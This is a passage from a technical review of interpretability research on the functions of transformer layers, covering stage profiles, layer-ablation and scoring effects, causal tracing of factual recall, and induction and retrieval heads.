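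By this rule, none of the labels in the Qwen table is ready to use. The early layers have only a probe result, and the last few have only a lens reading. Layers 21–24 have a strong patching result, but it comes from the whole residual stream, and there is no independent evidence that the answer first appears there. Patching only the outputs of those layers would help, and so would a digit probe that improved between layers 20 and 24 by more than the operands can explain. The label for layers 21–24 would be justified if both tests gave the expected result and the patches also worked in new templates.

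## What layers do across many tasks

Several research groups have profiled whole networks without focusing on one task, and their profiles can be used as a rough check on a new layer map. If a map places a task's main step in a range of layers that mostly do something else in other models, either the map is wrong or the task is unusual. The profiles give positions as relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so that a 12-layer model can be compared with an 80-layer one. The profiles are largely similar near the start and end of the network but differ in the middle.

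### Four proposed stages

The best-known profile comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, a paper they have since revised. It covers 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposes that all of them go through the same four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output; early attention stays close to the current token |
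| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | A probe for word meaning does best in the middle layers, where lens predictions are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the lens approaches the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens take over, and MLP outputs grow |

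The proposal grew out of two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Lad and colleagues ran each model on a million tokens of mixed text and either deleted one layer or swapped it with the next. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, but the damage varied greatly depending on which layer was changed. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting a single layer between these extremes did little harm, and swapping did even less.

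Two layers can do different jobs even if swapping them doesn't affect the score. In the four-layer example, layers 1 and 2 can be swapped this way, although one writes the sign and the other writes an irrelevant template marker. The swap shows only that neither layer needs the other's output. Deleting a middle layer can also be misleading, because self-repair can hide part of what the layer contributes.

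The case for the first stage is strongest at the first layer, which Lad and colleagues treat as an extension of the embedding. For the layers just after it, they rely on attention patterns. Early heads attend mostly to the nearest few tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 links the last token of a long word, such as "circumnavigate", to the word's first token, and doesn't show this pattern on unrelated tokens. Csordás and colleagues point out that the falling share of attention on nearby tokens is ambiguous, because later layers might attend to more distant tokens or just spread their attention over more tokens.

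Feature engineering has the weakest support. The new evidence comes mostly from one linear probe, which predicts whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences and is most accurate in the middle layers. The remaining support comes from earlier probing and editing studies, but a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores something. The deletion experiments add no support, because the models tolerate deletions on both sides of the supposed boundary between the second and third stages.

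For the third stage, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding to find how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower those of a small set. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The lens's output approaches the final prediction fastest in the layers where their number is rising. In roughly the last tenth of the network, they become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. These counts come from weights alone, so they show what the neurons would do when active, not how much they contribute on real text.

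Lad and colleagues also trained probes on prediction neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of these neurons beat those on single neurons, and some beat the model's own top prediction. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons work as an ensemble. But adding informative inputs improves almost any classifier, and the probes were trained on labelled examples of this exact question.

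The evidence for residual sharpening includes an intervention. Running a block of five layers twice made the output distribution more concentrated when the block came from the later half of the model. We would expect this if late layers suppress weak candidates, but also if they keep boosting the leading candidate.

Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate and say that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may depart from the average. So a transition at 40% of the depth instead of 50% isn't by itself a reason to doubt a new map.

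### A change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found a much sharper boundary in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They applied several measurements to the same model, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Nearly all of the measurements change close to the middle:

| Measurement | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the layer's output relative to the stream | Fairly steady | Drops sharply, then rises in the last few layers |
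| Cosine similarity of the layer's output with the stream | Near zero at first, then positive, then mostly negative | Positive |
| Effect of skipping the layer on later layers' outputs | Large | Small |
| Effect of skipping the layer on predictions, including the current token's | Large | About as large |
| Effect of skipping the layer at earlier tokens on later tokens | Large | Very small, except for a few layers at the top |
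| Logit lens compared with the final prediction | Far from it | Moves steadily closer |
| Integrated gradients for the prompt's tokens | Substantial | Minimal |

The first row shows ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, the length of what a layer adds divided by the length of the stream it adds to. Some decline in this ratio with depth is normal, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, the ratio would be about 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Ordinary growth therefore explains a gradual decline but not a sudden drop.

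A layer's output can be long without being useful. In the four-layer example, layer 2 is irrelevant but has a ratio of 0.5, higher than the 0.27 for layer 4, which adds a quarter of the score.

Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream as erasing what is in the stream, and a positive one as strengthening it. They warn that a layer can mix these operations. Layer 4 of the toy model mixes them by subtracting a third of x1 and writing a larger amount back from x2. Its cosine similarity with the stream is 0.80, which would suggest only strengthening.

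For the skipping experiments, they removed layer s and let the change carry through the rest of the network. They then measured how much each later layer's output changed:

change(l) = ‖o(l) − o′(l)‖ / ‖o(l)‖

where o(l) is layer l's output in the normal run and o′(l) its output with layer s missing. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the layer only up to a certain position and measured only after that position.

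Layers in the second half had little effect on the output of later layers, yet skipping them changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers work largely independently of each other to refine the prediction for the current token, rather than producing partial results for later tokens to use. The architecture partly explains the result for later tokens, because late layers have few attention sublayers above them to carry their output to other tokens. But that alone would make the effect on later tokens decline gradually instead of dropping abruptly in the middle of the model.

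They also tested how deep into the network each prompt token still affects the answer. They replaced the stream at one token, after one layer, with an average vector and recorded the change in the answer. On an arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps of the calculation didn't matter any deeper than those for earlier steps. The results were less clear for a question that required linking two facts, but the second half of the network again had little effect. Integrated gradients gave similar results, and the findings held in both the 8B and 70B models.

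Csordás and colleagues found that a depth score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question linked, at 20 examples per level. If models solved problems one step per group of layers, the score should have risen, because harder problems would use deeper layers. The score is an average layer number, like the expected layer used for BERT, but it weights each layer by how much skipping it affects later tokens. Fixed depth may not be inevitable, since small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of data changed little. The section on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning covers adaptive depth on relational tasks.

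Ten problems is a small sample, especially for the measure Csordás and colleagues use. They report the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because some late layers might do important work only rarely. Ten problems could easily miss such rare uses, and adding prompts can only raise the maximum. However, the contrast between the halves also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

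Qwen 3 32B differs from Llama, so a map of its layers shouldn't be expected to match the Llama profile. Its early layers barely build on each other's outputs at earlier tokens, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. It also uses all its layers, and the early ones change the residual stream less than the late ones do.

### Common words in early layers

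In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied what the tuned lens shows before it approaches the final prediction in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They grouped each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia and recorded which group the top prediction came from at each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, almost 80% of those early predictions had changed. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the 1,000 most frequent, that prediction changed nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first make a statistical guess and then refine it as they take in more context.

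Under the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known unreliability in early layers, which is plausible. But the common-word guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. Suppose a layer held no information about the next token. Training would then make the lens return the model's average prediction on every prompt. If "the" had the highest probability in that average, say 5%, the lens would always rank it first. Common words would therefore dominate the early layers even if the model had not represented any guess there.

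Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the tuned lens overrates common tokens. The average probability it gives each token in early layers is close to the average at the final layer, whereas the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability. When they retrained the tuned lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. Both results are evidence against this bias, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that early layers are uninformative, since a lens on an uninformative layer would also get the averages right.

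They also observed that the lens favours common words only at layers that hold little information about the next token. They argue that a lens falling back on averages would behave this way, while a biased lens would favour common words at every layer. The safer conclusion is that early layers hold little that a linear map can turn into a specific next word.

The same fallback could partly explain why some kinds of words appear at earlier layers than others. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first became the tuned lens's top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A lens that ranks common words first by default will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is a common word. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that rare tokens settle later under both the tuned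 lens and the logit lens. This is better evidence of a real difference, because the logit lens is not trained and so could not have learned such a default.

In one experiment that doesn't depend on a lens, Gupta and colleagues took the residual stream at the answer position of a sentiment question, which the model answers with "positive" or "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When they patched early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched layers after a fairly sharp transition, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens predicted the transition layer well in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where it ranked "neutral" highly even though that wasn't an option.

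They see this as causal evidence that models first collect the valid options and then reason between them. The patch shows when the stream at the answer position starts to fix the type of answer, but not that the choice between options comes later. Patching from one MMLU question to another would test that. If the choice does come later, there should be a range of layers where a sentiment patch changes the type of answer but a patch from another MMLU question doesn't yet change the letter.

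### How scoring changes the profile

MMLU also shows how much a profile can depend on the way researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two compare likelihoods, either of the answer options or of the text that continues the question. The third has the model write until it gives a final answer. They then ran other tasks, each with a single type of scoring:

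| Task | Scoring | Where removing a layer hurt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Likelihood | The earliest layers |
| MMLU | Generated answer | Middle and late layers too |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | Likelihood | Early layers, by up to 30 or 50 points depending on the accuracy measure; almost nothing later |
| Retrieving the value that goes with a key | Likelihood | The first few layers, by up to 80 points; almost nothing later |
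| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics | Likelihood | Early layers, by up to 6 or 8 points, continuing into the middle |
| GSM8K | Generated answer | Middle and late layers, by more than 50 points in the worst cases |

The MMLU comparison is the most useful one, because only the scoring changes. Generation makes more layers look necessary for at least two reasons. Under likelihood scoring, a model that can no longer find the answer still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. In free text, it can also fail by never giving a usable answer. Errors also accumulate over many tokens. Suppose removing a layer leaves 95% of a model's top predictions unchanged, which is at the upper end of what Lad and colleagues found. If the changes were independent, only about 0.6% of 100-token answers would stay identical. Many of the changed words wouldn't affect the result, but a layer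 that looks dispensable on ordinary text could still matter for a long solution.

Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Most of their comparison confounds the task with the scoring method, because they scored retrieval and HellaSwag by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. MathQA and HellaSwag share a scoring method, and MathQA depended on a wider range of layers, but the drops in performance were small, so this supports the conclusion only modestly. The retrieval result also varied between models. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing layer 8 or 10 also caused a marked drop.

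Some of the evidence that deep layers do reasoning comes from Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important. Removing certain single attention heads in layer 35, which Song and colleagues call reasoning heads, lowered accuracy by about 60 points. But layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0. Damage there could simply prevent the model from writing out an answer it had already worked out, and grading only the finished text would not distinguish this from a failure of reasoning.

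The paper's section on distillation doesn't support the abstract's claim that reasoning "relies heavily on deeper layers". In that section, Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. On GSM8K, both models were highly sensitive to the loss of shallow and middle layers, with drops of 60 points or more, while the deeper layers had more of a stabilising role. An earlier section reports that middle and deep layers matter most for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The two sections used somewhat different prompts, and Song and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

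Their weight-swapping experiments also suggest that the earlier layers matter more than the late ones. Copying one layer's output matrix from the base model into the distilled one lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in early and middle layers and by little in late ones. When they replaced layers cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few layers. The middle layers are the only ones that every part of the paper finds important for reasoning, so they are the safest to include in a reference profile.

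The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" are loose, since most benchmarks need both. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places 24 benchmarks on a continuum between the two. It treats the split between recall in lower layers and reasoning in upper layers as a hypothesis, and makes no causal claims from its layer-by-layer measurements.

### Similar updates and the value of depth

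*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that most middle layers do much the same work, whatever the benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This held for 99.6% of tokens. Most middle layers barely changed the other 0.4%, and the tokens they inspected from this group were the first in their documents.

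In deeper Pythia models, the first and last layers still made large turns, but the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Extra layers therefore seem to divide the work into smaller steps. If they added new levels of abstraction instead, the representations of simple inputs should stop changing early, but very few did.

Liu and colleagues consider two ways in which many small updates could improve a prediction. The layers might be small steps along a smooth path, or each might make its own imperfect attempt at the whole transformation, so that the errors average out. In the second case, each of L layers contributes an error of about 1/L. If the errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of the number of layers:

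total error ≈ √L × 1/L = 1/√L

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/L, where L is the depth.

To compare this with real models, they fitted a formula to about 200 training results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

loss = A/width^a + B/depth^b + C/data^c + E

The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a deeper one. After training, the exponent was about 3 when the target was smooth and about 1 when its layers were unrelated. The smooth case also started near 1 early in training, so the exponent alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. They therefore also rely on the weak correlation between neighbouring layers' updates, which a smooth path wouldn't produce.

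The averaging explanation fits some newer models less well. In most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, neighbouring layers partly oppose each other, which they shouldn't do if they independently approximate the same transformation.

Two layers that turn the residual stream by a similar angle may still have different functions, since they can turn it in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. When they traced a factual prompt through Pythia-12B, they found two such groups, which fits the research on fact recall in the next section.

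### Stages or gradual refinement

The two accounts, stages and gradual change, would be compatible if similar layers formed groups, and much of the evidence fits either one. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This would happen whether the larger model spread the same stages over more layers or made the same gradual changes in smaller steps.

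Swapping adjacent layers is a weak test of stages too, because both layers usually stay inside the same stage. A more informative test would move a layer by a fixed distance, sometimes within a proposed stage and sometimes across a boundary. If the stages are real, moves across a boundary should do more damage than moves within a stage.

The closest existing evidence comes from Lad and colleagues, who swapped layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared the layers' outputs before and after. In the second half of both models, each MLP's output stayed much the same in its new position and had little in common with the output of the layer it replaced. In the first half, the outputs overlapped more. This suggests that the way layers divide the work changes around the midpoint, and it is evidence against treating all the middle layers as interchangeable.

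There is good evidence that the first layer is distinct, and fairly good evidence that the last few are. A change near the middle appears in enough models to be worth looking for, though Qwen 3 32B is a clear exception. The division into four functions is a reasonable guide to what to test, but it is too uncertain for labelling the layers of a new map. Between the boundaries, gradual refinement describes the average well.

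An average over many tokens can still hide a layer that is decisive for one task. In the multiplication experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, patched answers began to take effect only at 79–86% of the depth, where layers mainly refine predictions according to the general profiles. A decisive step at 80% of the depth is therefore no reason to doubt a map, but a map probably contains a bug if it shows that the first layer can be deleted without harm.

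## Which layers retrieve facts and text from the prompt

"Retrieval" covers two tasks that may depend on different layers. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to recall a fact that training stored in its weights. To complete "The code for Oslo is 417. The code for Lima is 902. The code for Oslo is", it only has to find 417 in the prompt and copy it.

### Recalling a stored fact

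The usual account of factual recall comes from two studies of GPT models. For the Beats Music prompt, it has three steps:

1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, MLPs in early and middle layers add information associated with Beats Music, including its link to Apple. Researchers call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "owned", to the last token, "by".
3. In later layers, attention at "by" reads from the enriched vector at "Music" and writes "Apple". This is extraction.

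A token can only draw on tokens before it, so the vector at "Music" can't depend on the question that follows. To make the owner available there, the model has to add it along with other facts that may turn out to be irrelevant to the question.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence for enrichment in the causal tracing experiment that led to their editing method, ROME. They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, and ran each one in three ways:

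1. They ran the prompt normally and saved the activations.
2. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but put back a saved activation at one token and layer.

The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token raised the probability most at layer 15 (counting from 0), by 8.7 percentage points. As expected, restoring the vector at the prompt's last token in late layers also raised the probability.

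Meng and colleagues also restored sublayer outputs to find which layers had produced this information. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had the larger effect at the prompt's last token, peaking around layer 32, where restoring its outputs brought the probability to 16.5%.

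In the most informative test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring one of the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring a higher layer still did. The vectors from the lowest layers therefore need further processing by the MLPs before they are useful. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

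### The effects of noise and windows

The peak layers are approximate. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The MLP peak at layer 17 covers layers 13–22, and the attention peak at layer 32 covers layers 28–37. If only layer 20 mattered, every window centred on layers 15 to 24 would show the same effect.

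The noise has to be strong, because at a third of the usual standard deviation it barely damaged the subject and left little to restore. Other types of noise had smaller effects but still allowed tracing, and the pattern remained when the noise also covered the token after the subject. The location of the peak is therefore fairly robust, but its height is less so because noise produces a much higher MLP peak than swapping in another subject.

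Averaging over prompts also hides exceptions. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the subject's last token, "Player". When it names the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi". A map based only on the subject's last token would miss the lookup in these cases.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Causal tracing doesn't directly show when information moves between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by preventing the last token from attending to chosen tokens. They blocked this attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model.

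Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. This order supports the second step of the account. However, some of the effect occurs because GPT models predict worse when the last token can't attend to the first one, whatever that token is. When the first token wasn't blocked, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, though the two peaks remained. When Geva and colleagues blocked one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation had no noticeable effect, so the relation probably reaches the last token over several layers.

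Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by applying the logit lens at the subject's last token and counting how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens approached 50% in the upper-middle layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

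This measure detects association, not knowledge of a particular fact. Each subject had more than 1,000 candidate tokens on average, and any uncommon word from a relevant paragraph counted. The lens is also inaccurate at early layers, which could exaggerate the rise. The zeroing results are stronger evidence because they compare readings at the same layer.

To detect extraction, Geva and colleagues projected each sublayer's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was the answer in at least one attention sublayer for 68.2% of the facts, and in at least one MLP sublayer for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. At the layers where extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy that vector's top-ranked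 token.

The test is strict because one sublayer has to rank the answer above every other token by itself. If several layers each contribute part of the answer, the test may detect no extraction.

Attention weights seem to store some of the facts. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the subject to the answer. They found 150 such heads, mostly in layers 24–45. Because this analysis approximates the subject's vector with its token embeddings, it supports the idea that attention stores facts but doesn't show how many. Still, it's a reason not to label the early MLPs as the place where a model stores its facts.

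### Evidence from newer models

The transfer from subject to last token also appears in Gemma-3-4B-it, a newer model with 34 layers, in a test that didn't use noise. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "Russia". They then replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt with "Japan" instead. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow", because the information about Russia had already reached the later tokens.

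This handoff occurs 62–65% of the way through the layers, within the 60–79% range where attention at the last token mattered most in GPT-2 XL. It is encouraging that results from two such different models and methods agree, but one relation isn't enough to establish a general boundary.

The enrichment step varies more among newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token usually had a large effect. In Qwen 2.5 and the DeepSeek models built on it, restoring early attention outputs also usually had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention layers.

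Their own blocking test points the other way. It restores the stream but keeps one sublayer's output at its noisy value, then measures how much of the restoration effect disappears. These are the results for the layers where the effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Effect lost when attention stays noisy | Effect lost when the MLP stays noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
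| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention's contribution, because information can take another route when one is blocked. They prefer a third experiment, in which they zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token and counted related words among the model's top 50 tokens. Zeroing early attention outputs lowered the count substantially in most Qwen models.

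A simpler explanation fits all three results. Early attention may gather the parts of a name at the name's last token, and the MLPs may then look up the facts. Restoring the attention output would repair the MLPs' input, and zeroing the attention output would leave them without the full name. Neither result would mean that attention stores the fact. Testing single-token subjects would help distinguish the two explanations, since these subjects have no parts to gather. If early attention still mattered as much for them, the storage explanation would be more convincing.

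The results don't split cleanly by model family either. Zeroing early attention also hurt most in Llama-3.2-3B, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Early layers seem to process the subject in all these families, but the roles of attention and MLPs may vary.

Individual heads can also change roles during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall across 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They traced which components contributed to each token and gave a head a role if it contributed often enough. The number of heads with a role rose from 113 in the first checkpoint to 423 in the finished model. Heads in layers 10–18 kept their roles more consistently than those in early or late layers.

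The heads that contributed only to the answers for particular facts changed most during training. Those in the last of the 40 checkpoints had an overlap of 0.2 with those in the finished model, where 1 would mean identical sets. But that checkpoint was trained on 838 billion tokens and the finished model on about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of further training in which to change. The tracing involved no interventions, so it shows which heads contributed but not which were necessary. A map that names individual heads should at least specify the checkpoint.

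### The same fact in several languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model uses the same layers and vectors to recall a fact in different languages, such as that Paris is the capital of France in English and Spanish. The study covers EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, with facts in English and ten other languages, but leaves out languages in which a model got too few facts right. EuroLLM and XGLM have the same general design as GPT, while mT5 has a separate encoder that processes the prompt before a decoder generates the answer.

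Causal tracing showed that early MLPs at the subject's last token were important in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English. All three models also relied on late-layer MLPs at the last token, whereas GPT-2 XL relied mostly on attention there. In EuroLLM and XGLM, late MLPs often produced the answer when no earlier attention layer had done so, though attention still dominated for English.

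Fierro and colleagues then took the last token's vector from an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer of another prompt. Depending on the layer, the new output shows what the vector already contains:

| Source of the vector | Prompt that receives it | Output | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not yet the answer |
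| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París" | The relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", without the Spanish accent | The relation and the output language, but not yet the answer |

In EuroLLM and XGLM, patching middle layers produced the outputs in the second row, and patching later layers, just before extraction began, produced those in the third. The last token therefore receives the relation before the language. In mT5, it receives both at about the same time.

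In the third row, a request formed in English works on a subject given in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that extraction depends on the language but enrichment doesn't. The patches support this well for the prompts they tested, all of which the models answered correctly. They show that the English and Spanish subject vectors are similar enough for the same request to work on both, but not that the vectors are identical. In a layer map, the enrichment range from one language is therefore a reasonable first guess for another, but the extraction range needs to be measured again.

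These patches are also better evidence than blocking attention for the second step of the account. When Fierro and colleagues blocked attention to the relation tokens in EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked in both early and late layers, so the order was unclear. Patching showed that, at the last token, the relation was present before the answer was.

### Copying with induction heads

To copy text from the prompt, the model has to find the right place in it, but it doesn't need a stored fact. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small two-layer models. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If the prompt contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

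It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head writes a record at each position of which token came just before. At B, the record is "A came before".
2. When A appears again, the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds B.
3. The induction head attends to B and copies it to the current position, where it raises B's logit.

An induction head of this type can't be in the first layer, because it needs a record that an earlier layer wrote. This mechanism alone is not enough for the Oslo prompt, because the tokens "code for" and "is" precede both numbers. The model also has to use "Oslo" to choose between them.

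To find induction heads, researchers can give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, using random tokens so that memorised phrases can't help. If the sequence has 50 tokens, an induction head at each token in the second copy should attend to the position 49 places back, which holds the token that came next in the first copy. A head's score is its average attention weight on that position. Attention alone doesn't prove that a head copies anything, so the next step is to ablate the high-scoring heads and check whether predictions in the second copy get worse.

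In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers who traced the indirect-object circuit in 2022 found the main previous-token heads in layers 3 and 5 of 12, the induction heads mostly in layers 6 and 7, and the name movers in layers 10 and 11. In this circuit, the induction heads help detect that a name has occurred twice and the name movers copy the other name to the output, so the lookup begins around the middle of the network and ends near the last layer. A logit lens would detect mainly the copying step, which may be why "plasma", the repeated word in nostalgebraist's example, appeared only in the final layers.

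### Retrieval heads in long prompts

A retrieval head is an attention head that copies relevant text from a long prompt. To test for one, researchers usually hide a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated document and ask the model a question that the sentence answers. Whenever the model writes a token from the needle, they check whether the head's strongest attention falls on that same token in the document. A head that does this for six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6.

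A head can be both an induction head and a retrieval head, but the tests for the two differ. An induction head needs a repeated sequence to follow, whereas a retrieval head may find its target from a question in different words. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that fewer than 5% of attention heads in the models it studied were retrieval heads. Removing them made the models fail to find the target text, while removing other heads at random had little effect. Mostly the same heads did the copying after further training extended a model to longer prompts, which suggests that a map of these heads from shorter prompts remains useful for longer ones. But the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases.

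A few such heads can matter more than any whole layer because they are spread across the network. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 5% is about 51 heads, or 1.6 per layer. Removing one layer removes about 3% of them on average, and the rest can still do the copying. Removing all 51 leaves none to do it, even though about 95% of the model's attention heads remain.

This could explain why Song and colleagues found that removing a layer hurt key-value lookup mainly when the layer was one of the first few. Those layers prepare the tokens for every later head, so they have no equivalent backup. The result doesn't show that the early layers do the copying.

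Heads in the same layer can also have opposing effects. Layer 11 of GPT-2 small, for example, contains both a name mover and one of the heads that make the right name less likely. For copying tasks, it therefore makes sense to measure heads even when the map reports only layers.

### Layer ranges for retrieval

The percentages below are relative depths, with layers counted from 1. An asterisk marks a range that only one method supports.

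| Model | Task or step | Method | Layer range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Enriching the subject | Causal tracing; zeroing MLP outputs, which also implicates earlier layers | 29–48%* |
| GPT-2 XL | Moving the relation to the last token | Blocking attention | Early to middle layers, before the subject* |
| GPT-2 XL | Extracting the answer | Causal tracing; blocking attention; projecting attention outputs onto the vocabulary | About 60–79% |
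| Gemma-3-4B-it | Handing over the country to later tokens | Patching the stream | 62–65%* |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Processing the subject with attention | Causal tracing; zeroing attention outputs | Early layers, but their function is disputed |
| EuroLLM | Moving the relation, then the output language, to the last token | Patching the stream between languages | Middle layers, then just before extraction* |
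| GPT-2 small | Detecting a repeated name with induction heads | Attention patterns; patching | 50–58% |
| GPT-2 small | Copying the right name to the output | Patching; direct logit attribution | 83–92% |

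## Which layers carry out arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

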